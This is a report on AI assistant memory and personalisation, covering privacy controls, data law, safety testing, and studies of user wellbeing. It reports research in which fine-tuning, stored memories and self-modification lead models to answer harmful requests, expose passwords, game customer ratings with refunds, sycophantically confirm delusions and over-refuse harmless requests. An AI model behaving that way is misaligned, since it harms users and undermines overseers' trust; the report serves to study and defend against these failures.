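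When people add several accounts to the same Accounts Center, Meta AI by default remembers details across all of them. Someone who keeps a second account for a support group may not expect that.

A chat without memory should neither read the user's profile nor add to it, but products don't always make clear which of these a setting prevents. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create memories, and the user chooses at the start whether the chat can read existing ones. Turning off personalisation for one Gemini chat stops it from reading the profile, but Google still saves the chat and may use it to personalise later ones. To prevent that, the user has to start a temporary chat.

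The provider may also keep a copy for a while. According to MacRumors (2026), Google stores temporary chats for up to three days and OpenAI for 30. Anthropic's business customers can export their employees' incognito chats. Meta's Incognito Chat goes furthest in protecting privacy. The Decoder reports Mark Zuckerberg's claim that it runs in a protected environment that Meta can't access, and that the conversation disappears when the session ends. This kind of privacy can also remove evidence that people need when they sue over harmful advice. MacRumors points out that lawsuits against OpenAI have relied on recovered chat logs.

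People can also avoid revealing a fact. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites questions before the user sends them. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on 36 questions, human reviewers judged that about nine in ten rewrites still served the original purpose. The tool can't help when the answer depends on the personal detail, as it does for the runner with a nut allergy.

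### Taking a profile to another provider

People who have used one assistant for two years may stay because starting again would be tedious. Portability, the ability to take their data elsewhere, makes it easier to leave. In March 2026 Google introduced a tool for importing memories and chats into Gemini. *Make the switch*, by Sanglaji, presents the tool as a way to avoid starting over.

Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to move memories and chats from another assistant to Gemini. Gemini gives the user a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which writes out what it has stored about them. The user then pastes the reply into Gemini. They can separately upload their old chats as a file of up to 5 gigabytes. People who move their whole history give a second company years of private conversations, which Google may use to train its models. At the end of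 April, the tool wasn't available in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, though Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces it for the UK.

The method needs no cooperation between companies, but it relies on the old model to report what separate software has stored. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt meant to make that report more faithful. It requests the user's own words, the date of each memory and confirmation that the list is complete. The confirmation is weak evidence, because the software may have shown the old model only part of what it stores. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not take in some imported memories, especially personal details unrelated to work.

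A mistake can become harder to correct when it is transferred to a new assistant. Suppose the old assistant inferred that the runner wants strict training plans, though she had asked for one only once. If the export lists "prefers strict plans", the new assistant can't check the original conversation and may treat the inference as something she said. She may also import an instruction without the later message that cancelled it, as Alice could with her order to refuse unhealthy food. People should be able to edit the text before importing it, and the new system should mark imported entries as unconfirmed until the user approves them.

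The Human Context Protocol, a research proposal, would keep the profile with the person. Assistants would request the parts they need, and the person could limit or withdraw each one's access. The runner could let a fitness assistant read her training history but not her work projects, and she would have to correct a mistake only once. Until she did, the mistake would reach every assistant she used. Withdrawing access wouldn't remove anything an assistant had already copied or trained on.

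Per-user weights are much less portable, because an adapter works properly only with the model it was trained on. A rival provider would need the original conversations or a written description of what the adapter had learned.

### What the law requires

The GDPR gives people in the EU four rights that matter here, and all of them fit stored text better than weights.

*Access* covers the data itself and information such as why the company uses it and how long it will keep it. The company normally has a month to respond. Access also covers inferences, because the EU's highest court held in 2017 that personal data includes opinions and assessments about someone, so a summary that omits them shouldn't satisfy a formal request. An adapter trained on one person's conversations is probably personal data too. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy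 regulators, said that developers can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. But the law requires companies to communicate in an intelligible form, and the runner could learn nothing from a file of several million numbers. It isn't settled what an intelligible copy of an adapter would look like.

*Correcting* a wrong date of birth is simple, but correcting a judgement is harder. If the system has recorded that someone fears failure, that person and the company may disagree about whether the record is accurate. Under the GDPR, people can add their own statement to incomplete data, which is easy in a text profile. If the information is stored in an adapter's weights, the nearest equivalent is to retrain the adapter or add text that overrides it.

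*Erasure* applies when, for example, the company no longer needs the data or the person withdraws the consent the company relied on. Exceptions include data needed for legal claims. If the system stores what it learned as text, erasure should cover its inferences as well as the chats they came from. If it stores this in weights, it is unsettled whether the company must retrain the model or may block it from revealing the fact. Blocking seems inadequate for an adapter, which could still shape answers without mentioning the marathon.

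*Portability* is narrower than access. It covers data that people provided, if the company processes it automatically under their consent or a contract. Under EU regulators' guidance, this includes records of what people did but not what the company inferred from those records. So the runner can demand her chats in a reusable format, but probably not the profile that ChatGPT built from them, although she can ask to see it. The same reasoning would exclude an adapter.

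The GDPR also restricts the use of special categories of data, such as health data, usually by requiring explicit consent. An assistant that asks before saving health details is therefore more likely to comply than one that saves them by default.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply to how a system uses information, whether it stores that information as text or in its weights. A case would be harder to prove if the information were in the weights, because no entry would show what the system relied on. It is also unclear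 how the manipulation ban applies to an assistant like Alice's, which learned to soothe her without anyone intending it and may harm her only slowly. The Act covers harmful effects as well as aims, and its preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, but the harm must still be significant.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. The law was written for feeds and search results. Whether an assistant's ordinary answers count as recommendations is unsettled, even when the service also searches the web. If they do, the obvious way to comply would be to let users turn off memory. A company using per-user weights would also have to let users turn those off, which is technically easy.

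In the US, New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. They regulate the conversation and give people no new right to see or delete what the companion remembers. Both require procedures for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human, and California requires them for users the company knows are minors. New York defines a companion partly by whether it retains information from earlier sessions to personalise later ones, which could cover information stored as text or in the model's weights. A general-purpose assistant may fall outside both laws, depending on how it behaves.

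California's general privacy law gives people rights to access, correct and delete their personal information. It counts inferences as personal information, and since 2025 it has stated that personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it. This could cover model weights trained for an individual user. But the right to deletion covers only information a business collected from the person, so it may not cover a memory the system inferred.

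### How to test whether a control is real

Someone judging a product can try the following in a test account:

1. Mention an invented detail in passing, such as a cousin in Lisbon. Check whether a notice appears and whether the detail reaches the page that lists memories.
2. Ask questions that a good profile would help to answer. If the assistant uses something the page doesn't list, the page is incomplete.
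3. Correct the detail, then look again after the background process has had time to run. Look also for conclusions based on the old version.
4. Delete the detail by following the company's instructions, and count the steps. Wait as long as the company says deletion takes, then ask something indirect, such as where to spend a free weekend in Europe. Repeat the question several times and compare the answers with those from an account that never had the detail.
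5. Start a chat without memory. Check that it doesn't use the profile and that nothing from it appears later, and find out how long the provider keeps a copy.
6. Turn personalisation off. This should take no more steps than turning it on, and the assistant should still do its basic job. Find out whether advertising profiles, connected apps or per-user weights still affect the answers.
7. Export the profile. It should include inferences, with the date and source of each, in a form that the user can edit before another assistant reads it.
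8. Find out what people without an account can do about memories that mention them.

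## Keeping safeguards in place as the system changes

Developers mostly run safety tests before release, on one shared model that has no information about individual users. Six months later, the runner's assistant uses several hundred notes about her, or an adapter trained on her conversations, and nobody has tested that version. A product with 100 million users has 100 million such versions, all of which keep changing.

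Storing memories about a user does not change the model's parameters, so the model would still pass its original tests if the developer repeated them with an empty memory. Any loss of safety must come from the text that the software adds to the context, and other software can check or omit that text. Weights trained for each user contain no text to check, and training them can weaken refusals on subjects the user has never mentioned.

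### How harmless training weakens safeguards

The early evidence comes from models that are now obsolete. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 5.5% of test requests before fine-tuning and 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. A small Llama-2 model went from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing 500 examples of safe behaviour into the training data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo down to 19.7%, and 1,000 examples did no better.

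The same paper found that ten examples with no openly harmful content could do far more damage. The examples trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent", and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to as much as 87.3%. This was a deliberate attack, but an adapter trained on the ratings of someone who dislikes refusals might have a similar, weaker effect.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, explain the loss as catastrophic forgetting, with safe behaviour as the first task and the user's data as the second. One remedy they tested refines the penalty on moving away from old parameters:

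L(θ) = L_user(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Here θᵢ,safe is the value of parameter i in the safe model, and Fᵢ estimates how much safe behaviour depends on that parameter. Training can then freely change the parameters that matter little for safety. The most effective remedy was to store some harmful requests along with the safe model's raw scores for each possible next token. The new model was then trained to keep producing similar scores. This reduced harmful answers in three model families without hurting performance on the users' tasks.

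A personal assistant would go through many rounds of training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested three rounds in a row, training two small models on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. On average, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral. Llama's final share ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order, so a developer who tests one sequence of updates learns little about another.

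They also compared two ways of using stored safety examples. The table gives Mistral's results, averaged over three of the orders. The last column covers harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| The three tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks, plus copying the original model's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% |
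| Tasks, plus examples of the right response | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks, plus both | 7.1% | 60.5% |

Copying the original model preserves its faults too. Training on correct responses nearly eliminates harmful answers, but the model then refuses two thirds of the harmless requests. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses would soon stop using it. Scores on the three tasks were similar across methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the problem.

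*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that this kind of loss is a structural property of fine-tuning. If so, filtering bad content out of users' conversations won't prevent it.

*Does Personalization Break Trust?* (2026), the most direct test of personalised weights, used a few examples to adapt models that recognise commands on a user's device. The adapted models were worse at rejecting requests outside their range on all five datasets, though part of the decline came from how confidence was measured. None of these experiments involved training an adapter on months of one person's conversations, so the size of the effect in a real assistant is unknown.

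### How true memories weaken safeguards

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, sent the same harmful requests to five models with and without true, harmless memories of a simulated user's ordinary life. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memories and to 24.5% to 29.3% with them, depending on the memory system. Relative increases across the models ranged from 16% to 244%, with the largest in DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 9.0% to 30.9%.

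Stored information about a user can lead a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. Guo and colleagues call the cause intent legitimation, meaning that the model uses this information to infer an innocent reason for the request. For example, if its memory includes that the user hikes, it treats a dangerous question about fire as a question about campfires. When they added conversations about a single theme, such as money troubles, harmful answers increased mainly in the matching category. A developer who tests memory with random notes and random harmful requests will therefore underestimate the risk.

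It is easy to misjudge whether risk grows as memories accumulate. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on real messages from Enron, an energy company, in the period before its collapse. Violations increased over time, but they also increased for an assistant with no memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive.

In one study, researchers kept the test questions fixed and varied only an office assistant's memory. They built up the memory from simulated work at a medical practice or a university. After every 200 interactions, they asked the same 40 questions without saving the answers to memory. They counted an unsafe answer as a failure only if the assistant answered the same question safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something it had stored. In one type of failure, the assistant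 passed one patient's details to another patient.

Systems that searched their whole history failed roughly 30% to 50% of the time, while one that kept only recent text mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions likely to cause problems, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The upward trend in failures mostly remained after they shuffled the history, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

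The same trend appeared in agents with access to a computer's files and commands. An agent would write itself a note on how to run a routine check, then follow the note in a later session and expose passwords. This happened more often as the agent's memory held more unrelated work, in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Claude Opus 4.6 worsened the least and Claude Haiku 4.5 the most. GPT-5.4's failure rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another. With 20 tasks, 10% is only two failures, but no agent ever pointed out the danger.

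### Agents that modify themselves

Some agents rewrite their own strategies, tools or parameters to do better at their tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how this affects safety. One coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds drawing lessons from ordinary programming problems. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its parameters hadn't changed.

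When two models trained themselves for 200 steps on tasks they had invented, their safety declined gradually. The safety of a simulated customer service agent with a memory held steady for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. A monthly check could easily miss such a sudden change until it had affected many people.

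Agents also wrote tools for one job and reused them carelessly in another. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the test cases ended unsafely. One agent made a tool to strip names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

The fixes helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

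### Whether memory can change what a goal means

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, an essay about future agents, argues that a system's goals can shift in practice even if nobody edits them, because how it applies those goals depends on its beliefs, and memory adds beliefs. Suppose an agent has learned to be helpful, harmless and honest to people. If it later concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and stores that conclusion, it will apply the same values very differently. The essay compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from. It identifies no easy way to block such lessons while keeping the useful ones.

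The service agent is a small example. Its job was still to serve customers well, but it had come to treat refunds as the way to do that. A personal assistant could change in the same way. Alice's assistant is supposed to look after her interests, but if it stores the note "Alice is happier when nobody mentions her health", it may start soothing her instead, even though its instructions haven't changed.

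People can read stored text, so someone could find that note and delete it. This is a good reason to prefer text to weights, and the refund logs show that people can use stored text to explain a failure afterwards.

Reading the memory entries works less well as prevention, because the reader has to recognise which ones matter. "Customer was pleased with refund" looks fine, and so did the memories that led models to excuse harmful requests. Rewriting entries can also remove the clues. It can drop the conditions on a note and, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns, change who a record is attributed to and what the system may use it for. Developers therefore need to read the entries and also test how the assistant behaves with the whole memory in place.

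### What the system may adapt

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, divide the decisions among three tiers:

1. **Limits for everyone.** The company that provides the model must block outputs that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence. The details depend on the country.
2. **Limits set by the provider.** The company behind the model or the application can add its own restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several views on a contested question.
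3. **Choices left to the user.** Within those limits, people decide what kind of answers they want.

A lower tier can't override a higher one, and the tiers call for different responses. The system should usually refuse a request that breaks a limit that applies to everyone. When a request breaks a provider's limit, the system may only need to give a warning, explain or offer support.

The table applies this to ten requests. Kirk and colleagues discuss bomb-making, threats and political views. The other placements are judgement calls, and a provider could reasonably make some of them differently.

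| Request | Tier | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Use a drier tone" | User | Do it |
| "Keep answers under 100 words" | User | Do it, unless that would cut a serious warning |
| "Never mention my running in work emails" | User | Do it |
| "Don't order me burgers on weeknights" | User | Do it, on terms she can cancel |
| "Give me the conservative case on tax" | Provider | Do it, without inventing facts or endorsing extremism |
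| "Play my boyfriend" | Provider | Follow the provider's rules, including any on age |
| "Stop telling me to see a doctor" | Provider | Drop routine reminders, but still warn of an emergency |
| "Tell me only agreeable news" | Provider | Choose cheerful stories, but don't distort events |
| "Write a message threatening to hurt my ex" | Everyone | Refuse |
| "I'm a chemist, so tell me how to build a bomb" | Everyone | Refuse |

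The request for agreeable news is the hardest to classify. People can choose what to read, and someone who is grieving may have good reason to avoid the headlines. But a filter that also hid a flood warning, or bad news about a company the user was about to invest in, would leave the user with a false picture. The provider can require the assistant to make exceptions for urgent warnings and for facts that bear on a decision, and to answer direct questions truthfully. The assistant should also remind the user now and then that the filter is on. As with a commitment, it should apply the filter only if the user asks for it.

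The framework gives most power to the model's provider, whose limits bind every application built on the model. Kirk and colleagues call this both an opportunity and a threat. The framework also deals mainly with what people ask for, but an adaptive system can drift past a limit without anyone asking it to.

To prevent that, the developer can keep the upper two tiers fixed as the system learns. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) likewise says that safety constraints must hold even when a user's profile suggests otherwise. The software could first judge whether a request is acceptable without consulting its memories of the user, then use them to decide how to answer. Memories could still make the assistant more careful, for instance if someone who has mentioned suicidal thoughts asks about doses. They shouldn't make it less careful unless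 the provider has verified the relevant fact, such as a nurse's registration, even though this will annoy some honest professionals.

### A maintenance procedure

The following steps apply to both memory and per-user weights:

1. **Keep versions of each user's state.** A version should record the shared model, the standing instructions, the memory, any adapter and the settings, because the same notes may have a different effect on a new model. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) recommends recording when, why and from which interaction the system created or changed each memory. Old versions should expire, and when a user deletes a fact, the developer must delete it from them too.
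2. **Test on simulated long-term users.** Create users with different lives, such as a lonely teenager, a nurse and someone in debt, and run each through months of conversation. Pause at intervals and ask a fixed set of questions without saving the answers. Include harmful requests that fit the person's life and harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Compare the results with the same model without memory or adapter, and keep the questions out of training.
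3. **Limit how much each update can change.** For memory, cap the number of entries a rewrite can alter, and don't let it turn a remark into a standing instruction. For weights, use a penalty or stored safety examples. Measure the total change since release as well, because small steps add up. If every weekly update may raise harmful answers by half a percentage point, a year of updates could raise them by 26 points.
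4. **Set alerts for drift.** Decide in advance what rise in harmful answers, needless refusals or flattery will stop further updates. Run the tests after any change to the shared model and after unusual events, as well as on a schedule.
5. **Roll back.** Return to the last version that passed, and fall back on the assistant without personalisation if none did. Reapply the user's later deletions, corrections and cancelled instructions, or Alice's old order to refuse fast food could come back. Tell the user what changed. A rollback can't recall an email the assistant has already sent.

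An assistant that passes 40 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. Running 300 tests on each of 100 million adapters would require 30 billion answers, so a developer would probably have to give most adapters a short test and only a sample of them the full one. This is another practical reason to keep personal information in text, because developers can then at least use simulated users to test the system that all users share.

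Checks that take less work can help decide where to look. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the request and the retrieved memories before the model answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the failures caused by memory in their two simulated workplaces, but judging by its scores, around half its alarms were false. An alarm could therefore reasonably trigger a second check or an answer without memory, but not an outright refusal.

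Measurements of a model's internals are less reliable. Researchers have linked refusal to a direction in the numbers that a model computes as it reads a request. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the version of Mistral that best preserved this direction answered 46.7% of harmful requests. The version that answered only 1.0% had moved much further from it, so an alert based on the direction alone would have flagged the safer version.

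### When an update takes away something people rely on

Restoring a safeguard also changes the assistant, and some users may experience that as a loss. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about two products, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each.

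The companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Some adult subscribers took the change as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model with GPT-5, which it had announced beforehand. Users reportedly found the new model colder and less sycophantic. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and about 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

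The data come from the wording of posts rather than from diagnoses, and people who post on such forums are probably more attached than most users. The smaller rise for ChatGPT is consistent with notice helping but doesn't prove it, because Replika is built for intimate relationships and lost a feature central to some of them. Notice didn't prevent the reaction. De Freitas worries that attachment to an AI leaves people open to emotional harm from a company's decisions, though he doesn't consider the attachment itself a problem.

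A developer shouldn't keep a dangerous behaviour because people have grown fond of it. If an assistant is encouraging self-harm, the developer should stop that at once and explain the change the same day. For ordinary updates, such as a new model or a less warm tone, the developer can give several weeks' notice, say plainly what will be different, and let people try the new version while the old one is still available. The old version should still get urgent safety fixes during that time.

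When a new model adds a safeguard, much of what users miss about the old one may have nothing to do with that safeguard. If the developer stores each user's preferred tone, shared jokes and history as text, it can carry them over to the new model and change only the behaviour that caused harm. It should test the result with some long-term users first, since the same text may produce a noticeably different character in the new model. Users should also be able to save their conversations before the change.

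When a company changes an AI companion, it should announce the change in its own name. A companion that says it is being taken away, or begs the user to stay subscribed, would exploit the user's attachment. For users who have relied on the companion heavily, the notice should arrive well before the update and say where to find human support.

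## Measuring what adaptation does to people

The Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT suggest that some people suffer when an assistant changes, but they are little evidence of how months of ordinary use affect people. To study those effects, researchers test how models behave, audit real conversations, or run trials that follow people over time.

Suppose a developer worries that its assistant makes too many choices for people. A test can show whether the model tends to pick a race for a runner who asks for help choosing one. An audit can show how often real users hand over such choices. To find out whether the assistant leaves people less able to choose for themselves, the developer needs a trial that randomly assigns people to different versions of the assistant.

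### Tests of the model

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six behaviours that they think support agency. GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 requests for each behaviour, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500. Another model, o3, started each answer at ten points and deducted points for faults. For example, when a student asks for help understanding a statistic without being given a direct explanation, an answer loses seven points for giving the solution away and four for asking no guiding questions.

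| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Weighs an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, against something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
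| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Newer models didn't always do better. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, because they tended to steer users back towards conventional benefits.

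A high score isn't always good for the user. Someone who has thought about a job offer for weeks may want a recommendation, and a model that withholds one loses no points for being unhelpful. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target. They also found that people disagree a lot about what supports agency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individual raters' agreement with the average of the other raters was only 0.32, while o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58.

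*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and broader test. It covers ten models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of those that tested for one. They did worst on learning, where these figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. Agency and purpose had the second-lowest score for desirable behaviour, at 56.0%, and models avoided the harmful behaviour in that area 43.9% of the time. In one case, a user was weighing two jobs and the assistant began by recommending one.

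These rates describe models under pressure. Experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations judged that the simulated user had pushed the model hard in 71% of them. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers, although both were also among the models being tested. Still, the majority view of outside experts matched Luna's judgment in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

Both benchmarks start each conversation without any history, so they don't test an assistant that has adapted to someone. A developer could repeat them with the memories of simulated long-term users, but this would still measure only the assistant's behaviour.

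### An audit of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined a random sample of consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for the potential for three kinds of distortion, one for each part of their definition of situational disempowerment.

| What could be distorted | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
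| Value judgements | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements in general | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

They also rated four amplifying factors, which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. The factors were treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Both the potential for distortion and signs of actual distortion mostly rose with the severity of each factor. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

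A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on every measure. In a check on 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Opus gave the same rating as a person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Opus also wrote summaries, which the researchers grouped to find patterns without reading private conversations.

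The most common cause of distorted beliefs was an assistant that agreed too readily. Users voiced a suspicion, the assistant confirmed it, and they built on the confirmation. Distorted actions often involved personal messages that the assistant wrote in full. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, and one summary includes the quote "it wasn't me".

The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software. These percentages count conversations where distortion could happen, whether or not it did. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor uses it well. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because they depend on evidence within the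 same conversation, and someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the assistant.

Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They gave below-average ratings when they had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regret. Ratings can therefore help detect some of the harm that users notice, but they can also be high when users are harmed without realizing it.

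Sharma and colleagues tested whether training would reinforce this by using a preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts that invited disempowering replies. Choosing this way barely changed how common such replies were. That is better than raw ratings would suggest, but developers can't count on a model like this to remove the problem.

Moderate or severe potential became more common across more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but the researchers are cautious about this apparent rise. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain it, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released around then, but the increase took several months. Users may also have become more open about their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.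 As models improve, fewer people complain about basic errors, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) is more reassuring. It rated how much control people kept in about 250,000 conversations and found that the human led in 72%, while the AI did most or all of the work in 18.2%. But control is a poor measure of what happened to people's beliefs, values and actions. Someone can lead a whole conversation and still have a delusion confirmed, and someone who lets an assistant convert a document may lose nothing they care about.

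### From flagged conversations to affected people

Suppose a developer builds a monitor to find severe distortion of beliefs in a million conversations. At a rate of 0.076%, 760 of the conversations contain it. If the monitor catches all 760 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,240, it produces about 999 false flags, so about 57% of its 1,759 flags are wrong.

The 0.1% false-flag rate is only an illustration. The rate for Sharma and colleagues' classifier must be lower, because it rated only 0.076% of all conversations as severe. But if it wrongly flagged even 0.03% of harmless conversations, about two fifths of its severe cases would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations can't detect errors that rare. To show with 95% confidence that the false-flag rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need to check about 30,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags.

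It is also tempting to turn the rate into a risk for each person. If someone has 1,000 conversations a year, and each has an independent 0.076% chance of being severe, the chance of at least one severe case is

1 − (1 − 0.00076)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53

or 53%. But the conversations almost certainly aren't independent. A person who believes that the neighbours are spying on them may return to the subject every night, while someone who only asks about spreadsheets may never have a severe case. If everyone had 1,000 conversations and all the severe ones came from 1% of users, those users would average 76 each and the other 99% would have none. The rate per conversation would still be 0.076%.

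Researchers would have to link each user's conversations to tell these possibilities apart. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't observe how an assistant adapted to a user or how that user changed.

### What the long trials found

Three large trials have followed people for days or weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests models with different degrees of relationship-seeking behaviour. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, mainly studies personalisation.

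| Trial | People | Length | What differed between groups | Did memory vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Text or voice, and topic | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Relationship-seeking, topic and memory | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five days, 15 to 20 minutes a day | No personalisation, a profile from a survey, or memory | Yes |

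Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Over the month, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the season or some other outside cause could explain both changes. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study, loneliness fell even in the control group, although people who had just used the chatbot were significantly less lonely than the controls on four of the seven days.

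In the ChatGPT trial, people who used voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after allowing for time spent, but these advantages faded with heavy use. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so it may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to use it more. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues from the same trial that using AI for emotional support makes people want more of it. That would be a form of preference influence, but the trial is weak evidence for it because everyone used a chatbot.

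Kirk and colleagues could test cause and effect more directly. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to make Llama-3.1-70B more or less relationship-seeking. At the high end, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user as a friend would. They compared these versions with ones steered towards a colder, more formal style.

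The relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while people's attachment grew. Averaged over the month, people who talked to these models reported about 6 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended, and they finished the trial more interested in AI companionship. Moderately relationship-seeking models had the strongest effects, and the most intensely relationship-seeking ones put people off.

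The researchers also found that about 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependence. The relationship-seeking models produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of the colder ones. But a month of using them had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

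Memory had much less effect. People noticed it, rating the assistant's memory of past conversations at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without. Yet it had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the assistant, or on their health. It did make the assistant seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, and AI in general seem more conscious, by 4.5 points.

Akbulut and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations about relationships. Over the five days, people came to feel closer to the assistant and to find it more useful, but personalisation made no significant difference to either change. It also did not make people accept impossible suggestions more often in a test of over-reliance.

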